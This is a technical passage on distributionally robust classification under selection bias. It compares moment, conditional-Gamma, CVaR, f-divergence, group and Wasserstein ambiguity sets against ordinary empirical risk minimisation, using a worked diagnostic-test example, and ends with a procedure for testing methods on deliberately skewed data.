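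This holds for the $D$ that is worst for $h^*$, so the worst-case risk of $h^*$ is no higher than that of $h$, and $h^*$ is a minimax rule. If the set contains $Q$, then $h^*$ is also the best rule for the full population. If the set contains $P$, as it does whenever the centre comes from a large skewed sample, ERM also finds such a rule.

Case A satisfies this condition. With the radii based on $\rho$, ill people with a positive test make up at least 26.9% of every permitted population, and healthy people with a positive test make up at most 9.0%. Healthy people with a negative test make up at least 39.8%, and ill people with a negative test at most 17.5%. So "predict $x$" is strictly better than any other rule in all of these populations. An analyst can check this from the centre and the radii alone, without knowing $Q$, but the conclusion about $Q$ still depends on coverage.

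With many features, there are too many cells to compare one by one. Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, suggest training once in the ordinary way and once robustly, then comparing the two worst-case losses. They study sets that contain reweighted versions of the training inputs, and prove that if one model is best throughout such a set, ordinary training also finds a model that is best throughout. This is because risk is linear in the distribution, so the difference in risk between the ordinary model and the one that is best throughout is linear too. That difference is never negative on the set, and it is zero at the training distribution. If the training distribution lies in the interior of the set, the difference must therefore be zero throughout the set.

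The same argument works for box sets, so if the two worst-case losses differ, no single rule is best throughout the set. With radii just large enough to cover $Q_B$, "predict $x$" has a worst-case risk of 42.4% and the minimax rule has 39.4%, so no such rule exists.

Finding no gap is weaker evidence. Wen and colleagues regard the exceptions as contrived and found none in their experiments, but exceptions are easy to produce with moment sets. For example, if the analyst constrains only the share of people whose test disagrees with their condition, "predict $x$" is the minimax rule at the radius that covers $Q_B$, but predicting that everyone is ill does better under $Q_B$.

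### Covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the best label for each input is the same in $P$ and $Q$. If every kind of input appears in the sample and the model is well-specified, meaning the family of rules contains the best rule, ERM finds that rule with enough data, and robust training adds only the certificate.

The same is true of models that predict probabilities. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short proof for the logarithmic loss. At each input, the expected loss of any model exceeds that of the true label probabilities by a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so averaging over a different mix of inputs can't change which model is best. The original result is from *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000), which shows that ordinary maximum likelihood is optimal in large samples when the model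 is correct, and that importance weights are optimal only when it is wrong.

A skewed sample can still be less efficient than a random one. If no input is more than $B$ times as common in the target as in training, a well-specified model's excess loss under $Q$ is at most $B$ times its excess loss under $P$. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this kind of density-ratio argument as classical. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a sharper result that needs no such $B$. For a broad class of models, the excess loss of maximum likelihood shrinks in proportion to

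$$\frac{\text{Tr}\big(\mathcal I_Q\,\mathcal I_P^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $\mathcal I_Q$ and $\mathcal I_P$ are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how informative a labelled case is about the model's parameters under each distribution. In a regression with normal noise and a single slope, the information is proportional to the average squared input. If that average is four times as large in the target population, the analyst needs about four times as many skewed cases as random ones. No other method that trains on the skewed cases can improve on maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor.

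These results fail when the model is too simple. Wen and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to a cubic curve. The line that fits best over a wide range of inputs differs from the one that fits best over a narrow range in the middle, so the best line depends on the inputs in the target population. Ge and colleagues show that weighted maximum likelihood is the minimax choice in some of these cases. They also argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well-specified. To the extent that this is true, covariate shift is a poor reason to use robust training, and selection related to the label, as in cases A and B, is a better one.

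### How far the robust rule can fall short

When none of these conditions holds, there is still a limit on the loss. Let $\mu_\infty$ be the weights that the method would learn from the exact moments of $Q$. If the set covers $Q$, the risk of the robust rule $h$ is at most its certificate. Since training minimizes the objective, the certificate is no larger than the objective's value at $\mu_\infty$:

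$$\text{risk}_Q(h)\ \le\ 1-\tau\cdot\mu_\infty+\varphi(\mu_\infty)+\lambda\cdot|\mu_\infty|.$$

Replacing $\tau$ by the true moments changes the right-hand side by at most another $\lambda\cdot|\mu_\infty|$, and what remains is $R_\Phi$. Therefore

$$\text{risk}_Q(h)\ \le\ R_\Phi+2\lambda\cdot|\mu_\infty|.$$

This is the excess-risk bound of Mazuelas and colleagues, who use it for samples from the target distribution. There, $\lambda$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, and the bound guarantees that the rule's risk approaches $R_\Phi$ or better. With a skewed sample, the selection allowance in $\lambda$ does not shrink, so part of the bound remains however much data the analyst collects.

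The bound can be very loose. In case A, with the radii based on $\rho$, the weights $\mu_\infty$ are $-1$ on the two cells where "predict $x$" is wrong and 0 elsewhere. The second term is then $2(0.050+0.075)=0.25$, which gives a bound of 47.4% on a rule whose error is 22.4%. The bound is useful for showing which errors fade with more data, but the certificate is a better guide to their size. With 100,000 skewed cases, the certificate in case A is about 28.5%, and it can't fall below 26.5%. With 100,000 random cases, it would be about 24.4% and would fall towards 22.4% with more data.

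In case A the remaining gap is only in the certificate. In case B it also affects the rule, as the table shows.

| Rule | Error in case A | Error in case B |
|---|---|---|
| "Predict $x$" | 22.4% | 42.4% |
| Coin flip after a negative test | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| Call everyone ill | 56.4% | 36.4% |

In case B, ERM on the skewed sample gives "predict $x$", robust training with the separate radii that just cover $Q_B$ gives the coin flip, and training on the full population gives "call everyone ill". Robust training thus recovers half of the six points lost to the skew, but only if the analyst has allowed for a bias as large as 0.28 in one cell. An analyst who believes that $|\rho|\le0.25$ would still choose "predict $x$" and recover nothing. If the analyst allows for the larger bias and case A turns out to be true, the coin flip loses 17 points.

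### Why no method can be optimal in both cases

A better algorithm would not remove this dilemma, because any method that uses only the skewed sample must treat cases A and B alike.

To see what this costs, let $b$ be the probability with which a method ends up calling a person with a negative test ill, averaged over possible samples and any randomness in the method. Everyone with a positive test should be called ill in both cases, so assume the method does that. Its expected error is

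$$0.224+0.34\,b\ \text{ in case A},\qquad 0.424-0.06\,b\ \text{ in case B}.$$

The best choice is $b=0$ in case A and $b=1$ in case B. The error is above 39.4% in case B if $b$ is below one half, and in case A if $b$ is above one half. So every method has an expected error of at least 39.4% in one of the two populations, even with unlimited skewed data.

Another standard is how far a method falls short of the best rule in each case. The shortfalls are $0.34b$ and $0.06(1-b)$, which are equal at $b=0.15$, so every method falls short by at least 5.1 points in one of the cases. By this standard, a much smaller $b$ than the minimax rule's one half is preferable, because mistakes in case A increase the shortfall much more. The choice between these standards depends on what the analyst wants to avoid, not on the data.

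### How many random cases a skewed sample is worth

Random labelled cases do distinguish A from B, so it is useful to know how many would do the work of a large skewed sample. In case A, the sample understates the share of people who are ill with a negative test by 0.060. Setting the first sampling radius from Mazuelas and colleagues equal to this bias and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{2\log 160}{0.06^2}\approx 2{,}820.$$

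For this moment, a random sample of about 2,800 people guarantees the same accuracy as an unlimited skewed sample. But the formula behind that number is conservative, and the number depends heavily on how we measure the random sample's error.

| Measure of the random sample's error | Cases equivalent to a bias of 0.06 (case A) | Cases equivalent to a bias of 0.28 (case B) |
|---|---|---|
| General radius, 95% confidence for all four cells | 2,820 | 130 |
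| Hoeffding radius for yes-or-no features, same confidence | 705 | 32 |
| One standard deviation | 37 | 3 |

The first two rows matter to an analyst who needs a guarantee. The last row compares typical errors. By that measure, in case B, three randomly sampled people are as informative about this cell as millions of skewed records.

If the aim is only to choose the right rule, the analyst needs to know whether ill or healthy people are more common among those with a negative test. In case B, ill people with a negative test make up 38% of the population, and healthy people with a negative test make up 32%. By the normal approximation, a random sample of about 520 people is enough to identify the larger group with 95% probability. In case A the difference is so large that about 13 people would be enough. An analyst who can get a few hundred random labels should therefore probably do so before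 putting much effort into refining the radii.

### Fairness constraints as outside information

Another way to avoid the dilemma is to add an assumption. Research on fairness has found cases where a constraint on the classifier recovers the best rule for the full population from biased data alone.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) considers two demographic groups, with the disadvantaged group making up a share $r$ of the population. In both groups, the best rule approves the same fraction of people and misclassifies a random fraction $\eta$ of the group. The training data keep each positive example from the disadvantaged group only with probability $\beta$. The classifier must satisfy equal opportunity, meaning it approves the same fraction of truly positive people in each group.

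Because positive examples go missing at random, this fraction is the same in the biased data as in the population, for every rule. The constraint therefore never excludes the best rule. With unlimited data, the most accurate rule that satisfies the constraint on the biased data is the best rule for the population if

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big((1-\eta)\beta-\eta\big)>0.$$

Suppose $\eta$ and $\beta$ are both one third. Among disadvantaged people whom the best rule approves, two thirds are truly positive in the population, but only 40% are positive in the biased data. ERM alone would therefore reject the whole group. Equal opportunity would then require rejecting everyone in the other group too, which adds more errors on the biased data than it removes unless the disadvantaged group is at least three quarters of the population.

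The full theorem also allows for missing negative examples and for positive examples mislabelled as negative, with two inequalities instead of one. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) proves that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient in this model. It also extends the result to any data distribution and any family of rules, provided that the family's best rule satisfies equal opportunity and stays best under small changes to the label probabilities. This extension also requires positive and negative examples from the disadvantaged group to go missing at nearly the same rate.

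Demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, can exclude the best rule. Suppose half of each group is truly positive, the labels contain no noise, and half of the disadvantaged group's positive examples are missing. In the biased data, the best rule then approves one third of the disadvantaged group and half of the other group, so demographic parity rules it out.

These results rely on the assumptions that the best rule is fair and that selection is random among people with the same group and label. The running example violates the second assumption, because selection among ill people also depends on the test result.

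Under other assumptions, a fairness constraint can increase the error. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, study risk parity, which requires the same average loss in each group. They assume that each group's risks are the same in the training and target populations, so only the groups' shares differ. Parity then helps only if the majority's share of the target population is below a threshold.

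An example in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (Słowik and Bottou, 2022) illustrates where that threshold can lie. A linear classifier trained the ordinary way got 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority right. One trained to minimize loss on the worse-off group got 83% and 82% right. The second classifier has the lower overall error only if the majority makes up less than about 63% of the population. Maity and colleagues construct a case in which the best rule for the target population is fair, but enforcing fairness on the biased data still makes the classifier worse on that population.

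### When robust training equals ERM on other data

The group-robust classifier in that example could also have come from ordinary training on a rebalanced dataset. Słowik and Bottou prove that a robust solution over a finite collection of distributions is a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of the average loss on some mixture of them. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, this point is a minimum, so ERM on the right mixture solves the robust problem. If the loss is non-convex, the point can be a maximum, although they expect this to be rare in large neural networks. They extend the result to infinite collections under mild conditions.

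If the collection contains only $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, the right mixture is 15% $Q_A$ and 85% $Q_B$. In that mixture, ill and healthy people are equally common after a negative test. The coin rule, "predict $x$" and "call everyone ill" all have an error of 39.4%, so ERM on the mixture won't necessarily choose the robust rule. The logarithmic loss avoids such ties, because the best probabilities for a given mixture are unique.

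Weights based on both $x$ and $y$ would also reproduce full-population training, but the sample alone doesn't determine them. The weights that solve the robust problem depend on the ambiguity set. Słowik and Bottou likewise conclude that no single unbiased dataset makes robust training unnecessary. In an earlier version of their paper, *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021), they recommend first training a separate model for each subpopulation. If those models perform unacceptably, a robust model that must serve every subpopulation can't do better.

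For some ambiguity sets, robust training is equivalent to ERM on the original data. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove this for sets defined by an $f$-divergence, a family of distances based on the ratio $Q(x,y)/P(x,y)$. With the 0-1 loss and deterministic rules, all errors have the same loss, so the adversary gives them all the same extra weight. The worst-case risk then depends only on the error under $P$ and increases with that error until the risk reaches 100%. Robust training therefore picks the rule with the lowest error on the training distribution.

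One such distance is the chi-squared divergence, the average of $(Q/P-1)^2$ under $P$. The smallest chi-squared set that contains $Q_B$ has a radius of 0.88. Over this set, the worst-case risk is 46.5% for "predict $x$" and 100% for calling everyone ill. Robust training therefore yields "predict $x$", the ERM rule, although its risk under $Q_B$ is six points higher than that of calling everyone ill. A box set can lead to a different rule because its radii can differ between kinds of error, as they do in the smallest box that contains $Q_B$.

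## When moments are the wrong constraint

Moment sets suit an analyst who can put limits on averages, but many analysts have other kinds of knowledge, which other ambiguity sets can represent directly. For example, a survey team may have a view on how strongly distrust could affect response rates, a hospital may expect the same groups of patients in different proportions, and a laboratory may know that it is about to replace its scanner.

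### Limiting selection among people with the same inputs

The selection bound $\Gamma$ has so far served only to set radii for moments. Sahoo and colleagues use it to define the ambiguity set itself. Their model, conditional $\Gamma$-biased sampling, requires that for every input and label

$$\frac1\Gamma\ \le\ \frac{\Pr(s=1\mid x,y)}{\Pr(s=1\mid x)}\ \le\ \Gamma .$$

Selection may depend on the recorded inputs almost without limit, as long as no kind of input is missing from the sample. The bound $\Gamma$ applies to the part of selection that the inputs don't explain. With $\Gamma=2$, an ill person may be between half and twice as likely to enter the sample as the average person with the same inputs. With $\Gamma=1$, the model reduces to covariate shift.

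By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the middle equals $P(y\mid x)/Q(y\mid x)$, so the smallest valid $\Gamma$ follows from the label probabilities. The value of 1.88 for case A comes from people with a positive test, of whom 10% are healthy under $P$ and 18.8% under $Q_A$. In the unconditional version, which compares each case with the average over the whole population, the smallest valid $\Gamma$ is only 1.6. The conditional value is larger because people with a positive test are 0.85 times as common in $Q_A$ as in $P$, and $1.6/0.85=1.88$. In case B the conditional value is smaller, 3.26 against 3.8, because people with a negative test, whose illness the sample understates, are more common in the population than in the sample.

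The adversary uses the same weights as in the unconditional version, $\Gamma$ for the worst fraction $1/(\Gamma+1)$ of cases and $1/\Gamma$ for the rest, but now separately at each input. With $\Gamma=2$, the worst third of cases count double and the others count half. (With only a few labels, some cases at the boundary get a weight in between.)

Training would be awkward if we had to sort the losses at every input after each change to the rule. Sahoo and colleagues avoid this with a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 for financial risk. They add a threshold $a(x)$ and minimize the average over the training data of

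$$L_{\text{RU}}=\frac1\Gamma L+\Big(1-\frac1\Gamma\Big)a(x)+\Big(\Gamma-\frac1\Gamma\Big)\big(L-a(x)\big)_+ ,$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss. If $L$ is below the threshold, a small increase in $L$ raises this expression at rate $1/\Gamma$. Above the threshold, the rate is $\Gamma$. These are exactly the adversary's weights. Setting the derivative with respect to $a(x)$ to zero gives

$$\Pr\big(L>a(x)\mid x\big)=\frac{1-1/\Gamma}{\Gamma-1/\Gamma}=\frac{1}{\Gamma+1},$$

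so the best threshold also marks off the right fraction of cases. If the original loss is convex in the prediction, the new one is convex in the prediction and the threshold together. In practice, Sahoo and colleagues train one neural network for the rule and another for $a(x)$.

If both networks are flexible enough, the analyst doesn't need to know the target distribution of the inputs. With a restricted rule, such as a linear one, each case still needs the importance weight $Q(x)/P(x)$. If a network fits the training data perfectly, all the losses are zero and reweighting them changes nothing. Sahoo and colleagues therefore stop training early, at the point where $L_{\text{RU}}$ is lowest on held-out cases.

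In the running example with 0-1 loss, "predict $x$" is the minimax rule for every conditional $\Gamma$ up to 3. Beyond that, ill people could be the majority among those who test negative, and the minimax rule is to flip a coin for everyone who tests negative. The analyst therefore needs to judge only whether $\Gamma$ could exceed 3, which would mean that ill people with a negative test are less than a third as likely to enter the sample as the average person with a negative test. In case B, they are slightly less than a third as likely.

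The error bound does need a value for $\Gamma$. With $\Gamma=1.88$ and the known 34% of positive tests, "predict $x$" has a worst-case risk of 27.1% in case A, compared with a true error of 22.4%. The bound is loose because it applies the same $\Gamma$ to both test results, although 1.45 would be enough for people with a negative test.

### When an unconditional bound gives unhelpful advice

Sahoo and colleagues illustrate a drawback of the unconditional version with a numerical prediction problem. The input $x$ is 1 for three quarters of the training cases and 0 for the rest. When $x=1$, the outcome is 10 with probability two thirds and $-10$ with probability one third. When $x=0$, the outcome is 4 or $-4$ with the same probabilities. The loss is squared error, so ordinary training predicts the mean outcome for each input, which is $10/3$ when $x=1$ and $4/3$ when $x=0$.

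An analyst who suspects that the sample over-represents the positive outcomes should move both predictions towards zero. The table shows what each bound recommends.

| $\Gamma$ | Conditional, $x=0$ | Conditional, $x=1$ | Unconditional, $x=0$ | Unconditional, $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| 1.25 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 2.19 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

The conditional bound shrinks both predictions by the same factor. Under the unconditional bound, the prediction for $x=0$ does not change, and the prediction for $x=1$ drops below it when $\Gamma$ exceeds about 1.43, even though the outcomes for $x=1$ are a scaled-up version of those for $x=0$.

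This happens because the losses are much larger when $x=1$. The unconditional adversary raises the loss most by making $x=1$ more common, so it cuts both outcomes at $x=0$ to their minimum shares. Their ratio stays at two to one, so the best prediction there is still 1.33. But the prediction rule can already vary with $x$, so protection against a different mix of inputs is of little use here. The same thing can happen whenever outcomes are hard to predict for some inputs. In a simulation where the outcome was pure noise for part of the input range, the unconditional adversary concentrated on that part, and the predictions barely differed from those of ordinary training.

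### Divergence sets and conditional value-at-risk

The unconditional bound is one of a family of sets that limit the weights $r=Q/P$ over inputs and labels together. An $f$-divergence set requires $\mathbb E_P[f(r)]\le\delta$ for some convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. The chi-squared sets in the previous section use $(r-1)^2$, and $r\log r$ gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The chi-squared radius is the variance of the weights that would turn the sample into the population, which is 0.07 in case A and 0.88 in case B. Few people who know how a sample was collected could guess this variance.

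A conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) set is easier to interpret. It caps the weights at $1/\alpha$. Equivalently, $Q$ is a subpopulation making up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of $P$, as Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong describe in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*. The worst-case risk is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. The set suits an analyst who will use the classifier on an unidentified minority of the sampled population. Under selection bias, the sampled people are usually part of a larger target population, but the set can still cover that population if $\alpha$ is small enough. Case A needs $\alpha=0.625$ and case B needs 0.263. The worst-case risks of "predict $x$" are then 22.4% and 53.2%.

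Both kinds of set contain only reweightings of $P$, so they exclude any population with inputs that never occur under $P$. CVaR over inputs and labels together also tends to put weight on noise. Duchi and colleagues give an example in which 85% of the cases have noisy outcomes and a 15% minority follows a different pattern. The adversary mostly picks unlucky cases from the noisy majority, so training against it does little to improve predictions for the minority. Duchi and colleagues propose averaging the loss at each input first and letting the adversary choose only among inputs. But their basic version assumes that label probabilities given $x$ stay fixed. In the running example it would bound the error of "predict $x$" at 16.7%, which is too low in both cases. They also develop an extension that allows for unmeasured variables.

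### Why these sets can return the ordinary classifier

As mentioned in the previous section, Hu and colleagues proved that $f$-divergence sets yield the same rule as ERM. Their proof shows where another kind of set could give a different one.

Once the adversary has chosen its weights, we can replace the weights on all misclassified cases by their average $r_1$, and those on all correctly classified cases by their average $r_0$, without changing the total probability of error. Because $f$ is convex, averaging can't increase the divergence, so the new distribution is still in the set.

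The adversary therefore only has to choose two numbers. If the rule's error under $P$ is $p$, the problem is

$$\max_{r_0,r_1\ge0}\ p\,r_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad p f(r_1)+(1-p)f(r_0)\le\delta,\quad p\,r_1+(1-p)r_0=1 .$$

Nothing about the classifier appears here except $p$.

The maximum rises with $p$ until it reaches 100%. When $p$ is larger, the adversary can produce the same total error with weights closer to 1, then use the remaining permitted divergence to increase the error.

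*Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) traces the result to the loss. A 0-1 loss takes only two values, so its average determines its whole distribution, and many measures of risk collapse into the average. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) shows that, for CVaR, the worst-case risk of a deterministic rule is $\min\{1,p/\alpha\}$. A randomized rule can do better, but not always by a useful amount. With the CVaR set that just covers case B, the best randomized rule flips a coin for everybody, which lowers the worst case from 53.2% to 50%.

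Switching to a smooth loss doesn't solve the problem. Hu and colleagues show that, for common losses such as the logistic, training an unrestricted rule against an $f$-divergence set still gives the best labels for the training distribution. When the rule has a restricted form and a single numerical output, the solution is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which gives badly fitted cases even more influence.

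Conditional $\Gamma$ sets have a similar limitation. The argument applies at each input separately, so if the form of the rule is unrestricted, a deterministic rule trained with these sets and 0-1 loss chooses the same labels as ERM. The bound is more useful for predicted probabilities. With logarithmic loss and $\Gamma=1.88$, the robust rule gives an 81% chance of illness after a positive test and 31% after a negative one, while ERM gives 90% and 17%. The true figures in case A are 81% and 24%.

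### Does the objection apply to moment sets?

With a moment set, the argument can fail at the averaging step. For example, in the box with separate radii that just covers $Q_B$, the adversary against "predict $x$" raises healthy people with a positive test from 4% to 4.4% of the population and ill people with a negative test from 10% to 38%. Averaging the two weights would give both cells a weight of about 3, which would raise healthy people with a positive test to 12% of the population, but the box allows at most 4.4%. The adversary must therefore weight the two kinds of error differently, so the worst-case risk no longer depends on $p$ alone.

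The conclusion can fail too. In this box the minimax rule is the coin rule, whereas ERM chooses "predict $x$". A deterministic minimax rule can also differ from ERM. Suppose that 4% of a sample is ill with a rare symptom and 6% is healthy with it. ERM calls everyone with the symptom healthy. If the analyst thinks that ill people with the symptom could make up as much as 12% of the population, and healthy people with it at most 8%, the minimax rule calls everyone with the symptom ill, provided that the rest of the population can shrink to make room. With an $f$-divergence set centred on $P$, a deterministic minimax rule could not make that decision unless its worst-case risk were 100%.

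Moment sets avoid the objection only if the analyst knows something that distinguishes one kind of error from another. If the only moment is the share of people whose test disagrees with their condition, training returns "predict $x$" in both cases. Statistics from outside the sample are another way to avoid the objection, because they can move the centre of the set away from the sample. Every $f$-divergence ball around $P$ contains $P$, but a moment set with the correct class total for case B excludes it, and training with that set returns "predict ill for everyone".

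### Outliers and trimmed losses

A set that lets the adversary multiply the weight of high-loss cases also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the data. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on COMPAS, a dataset of about 5,000 criminal defendants, to predict who would reoffend. Both CVaR and chi-squared training gave lower accuracy than ERM, even for the worst-served demographic group, and accuracy swung widely during training.

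They then removed the 200 cases with the highest losses under ERM, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 cases were gone. On the remaining data, both robust methods were accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels barely affected ERM but brought back the robust methods' problems. This is good evidence that outliers were a cause, although removing the hardest fifth of a dataset probably also removes some correct records.

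When losses are unbounded, changing a single training case can reverse the choice of rule. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) constructs a problem with $n$ training cases where the losses have only a finite $p$-th moment and the probability that such a case exists is at least of order $n^{1-p}/(\log n)^2$. For $p=1.5$, this bound falls only slightly faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

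Zhai and colleagues' fix, DORO, assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training data may be arbitrary. At each step it ignores the fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch with the highest loss and applies CVaR or chi-squared training to the rest. The table gives the accuracy in the worst-served group on COMPAS and two larger datasets.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-squared | Chi-squared with DORO |
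|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

Trimming helped in every comparison, though several of the gains are small. The method needs more group information than it appears to, because Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose the final model, and found no satisfactory way to choose without them. They also couldn't interpret $\alpha$ as the size of the smallest group. On CelebA that group is about 0.8% of the data, but the best values of $\alpha$ were at least 10%.

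Under selection bias, trimming can remove the cases that matter, such as ill people with a negative test in case B. Suppose the sample contains no bad records, but the analyst trims 5% and uses the CVaR set with $\alpha=0.263$. The worst-case risk falls from a valid 53.2% to 36.0%, which is below the true error of 42.4%. Sahoo and colleagues describe the general conflict, which is that protection against corrupted data gives high-loss cases less weight, while protection against biased sampling gives them more. Calling a method "robust" is therefore ambiguous unless the problem it protects against is specified.

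Corrupt data affects moment sets less when the features are bounded. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the sample is corrupt, each moment moves by at most $\varepsilon$ times the feature's range, and the analyst can add that amount to the radius.

### Training for the worst group

If the data record which group each case belongs to, the adversary can reweight whole groups instead of single cases. Group robust training, or Group DRO, uses the set

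$$\mathcal U=\Big\{\sum_g\beta_g P_g:\ \beta_g\ge0,\ \sum_g\beta_g=1\Big\},$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$. The largest risk over this set is the risk in the worst group. The set assumes that selection changes the groups' shares and nothing within them. It has no radius unless the analyst limits the shares.

Hu and colleagues also tie the weights together in this way to answer their own objection. They use an $f$-divergence over groups to limit how far the group shares may move. With a chi-squared limit $\delta$ that isn't too large, the worst-case risk is the ordinary risk plus $\sqrt\delta$ times the standard deviation of the group risks, so a rule that neglects one group is penalized.

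On the standard Adult dataset, with the two classes as groups and a Kullback-Leibler limit, ERM and ordinary $f$-divergence training both had a worst-case error of 30.4% over the permitted class shares. Grouped training reduced this to 19.1%, but its error with unchanged shares was 18.7%, compared with 15.3% for ERM.

The result depends mostly on the choice of groups. In the running example, "predict $x$" is wrong for 21.7% of ill people and 7.4% of healthy people under $P$. If the groups are the ill and the healthy, no mixture has an error above 21.7%, so the set contains neither $Q_A$ nor $Q_B$. If the groups are the four cells, the set contains every distribution over them, and the best rule is a coin flip for everyone. Limiting each cell's share fixes that but gives the box set again. The method also needs some data from every group.

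### Moving cases instead of reweighting them

A Wasserstein set allows the adversary to change the cases themselves. The analyst defines the cost of turning one case into another, and the radius $\varepsilon$ limits the average cost. In the logistic regression method of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, with labels coded as $-1$ and $1$, the cost is

$$\|x-x'\|+\frac{\kappa}{2}|y-y'| ,$$

so changing a label costs $\kappa$. A large $\kappa$ expresses trust in the recorded labels. As $\kappa$ goes to infinity, labels can no longer change, and the training problem becomes

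$$\min_\beta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(1+e^{-y_i\beta\cdot x_i}\big)+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_* ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm that measures distances between inputs. This is ordinary regularized logistic regression, with the radius as the penalty strength.

These sets suit cases that resemble the sampled ones but have slightly different measurements, for example after a change of scanner. They can also contain inputs that don't appear in the sample. For selection bias, the radius must be large enough for the set to include the full population, with the missing people. If the missing 40% of a population are on average five years older than the sampled people, and age in years is the only input, the radius must be at least $0.4\times5=2$. If blood pressure is added as a second input, the set also depends on how many years of age are chosen to count as much as one unit of blood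 pressure.

In the running example, suppose that changing the test result and changing the label each add 1 to the distance per unit of probability moved. The distance from $P$ is then 0.084 to $Q_A$ and 0.284 to $Q_B$. Moving a given distance from $P$ can raise the error of "predict $x$" by the same amount, so its worst-case risks at these two radii are 22.4% and 42.4%, which equal its true errors on $Q_A$ and $Q_B$. But "predict $x$" is also the minimax rule at both radii, even though it is the wrong rule for the population in case B.

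Two methods from 2025 allow both the group shares and the distributions within groups to change. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) replace each $P_g$ in the group set with any distribution close to it. Each case may move by at most $\varepsilon_g$ in the network's last hidden layer, and its label stays fixed. They trained a classifier of hair colour on photographs in which no blond man wore glasses, then tested it on photographs in which all the blond men did. Accuracy in the worst group was 59.8% for Group DRO and 72.1% for their method. With the original data, the two were almost equal, at 89.3% and 90.4%.

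They set each group's radius to $\varepsilon_g=\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training cases in the group. This makes sense if the group is merely small, but less sense if its cases were selected unevenly, because four times as many photographs of blond men without glasses would halve the radius without showing what blond men with glasses look like.

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) limits the average movement in each group instead of the movement of each case. For neural networks, it replaces the limit with a penalty $\gamma$ per unit of distance. Training repeatedly moves each case to where its loss minus the penalty is highest, gives more weight to groups with high losses, and updates the model. The penalty makes the problem manageable, but the analyst no longer sets the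 limit directly.

The table shows which set fits each kind of knowledge. An analyst who has several kinds can often combine them, for example by adding a known class total to a limit on $\Gamma$.

| What the analyst knows | Suitable set | Meaning of the radius | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on averages or shares in the population | Moment set | Largest error in each average | Gives a weak bound if the features don't track the loss |
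| How strongly selection could depend on things the inputs don't explain | Conditional $\Gamma$ set | Largest factor between a case's chance of selection and the average for its inputs | The same factor applies to every input and label |
| Only a limit on selection overall | Unconditional $\Gamma$ or $f$-divergence set | Largest or typical size of the weights | Often returns the ERM rule; sensitive to outliers |
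| The target is an unidentified part of the sampled population | CVaR set | Smallest share the target could have | Often returns the ERM rule; sensitive to outliers |
| As in the previous row, but some records are wrong | CVaR set with DORO | Smallest share, plus the fraction of bad records | Can discard rare but genuine cases |
| Known groups will appear in different proportions | Group robust set | Permitted range of group shares | Needs group labels and data from every group |
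| Target cases resemble sampled ones but measurements may shift | Wasserstein set | Average distance a case may move | Depends on how the analyst measures distance |
| Group shares will change and small groups may be unrepresentative | Group set with Wasserstein balls | Distance cases may move within each group | Radii based on group size ignore selection |

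## Testing the method on deliberately skewed data

In real use, nobody can measure a classifier's error on the people missing from the training sample, because their labels are unknown. An experimenter can measure this error by starting with a dataset that includes everyone and leaving some people out of the training sample on purpose.

### A test procedure

The test needs a large labelled dataset to stand for the full population.

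1. Set aside a random part of the dataset for measuring errors. With 10,000 cases, the estimated error is within about one percentage point of the true one.
2. Write down a selection rule, which gives each remaining case a probability of belonging to the sampled subpopulation. Apply the rule, then draw $n$ training cases from the subpopulation.
3. Fix the features and radii, using only information that a real analyst would have.
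4. On the skewed sample, train one classifier by ERM, one with importance weights and one by the robust method. Train two more, by ERM and by the robust method, on a random sample of $n$ cases.
5. Measure every classifier's error on the cases from step 1, and check whether the robust classifier's error is at or below its certificate.
6. Repeat with new draws, several radii and several selection rules.

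The random sample is the same size as the skewed one, so a difference in error comes from the skew rather than the amount of data. Running the robust method on the random sample, with radii that account only for sampling error, shows how much the features limit the classifier even without selection bias.

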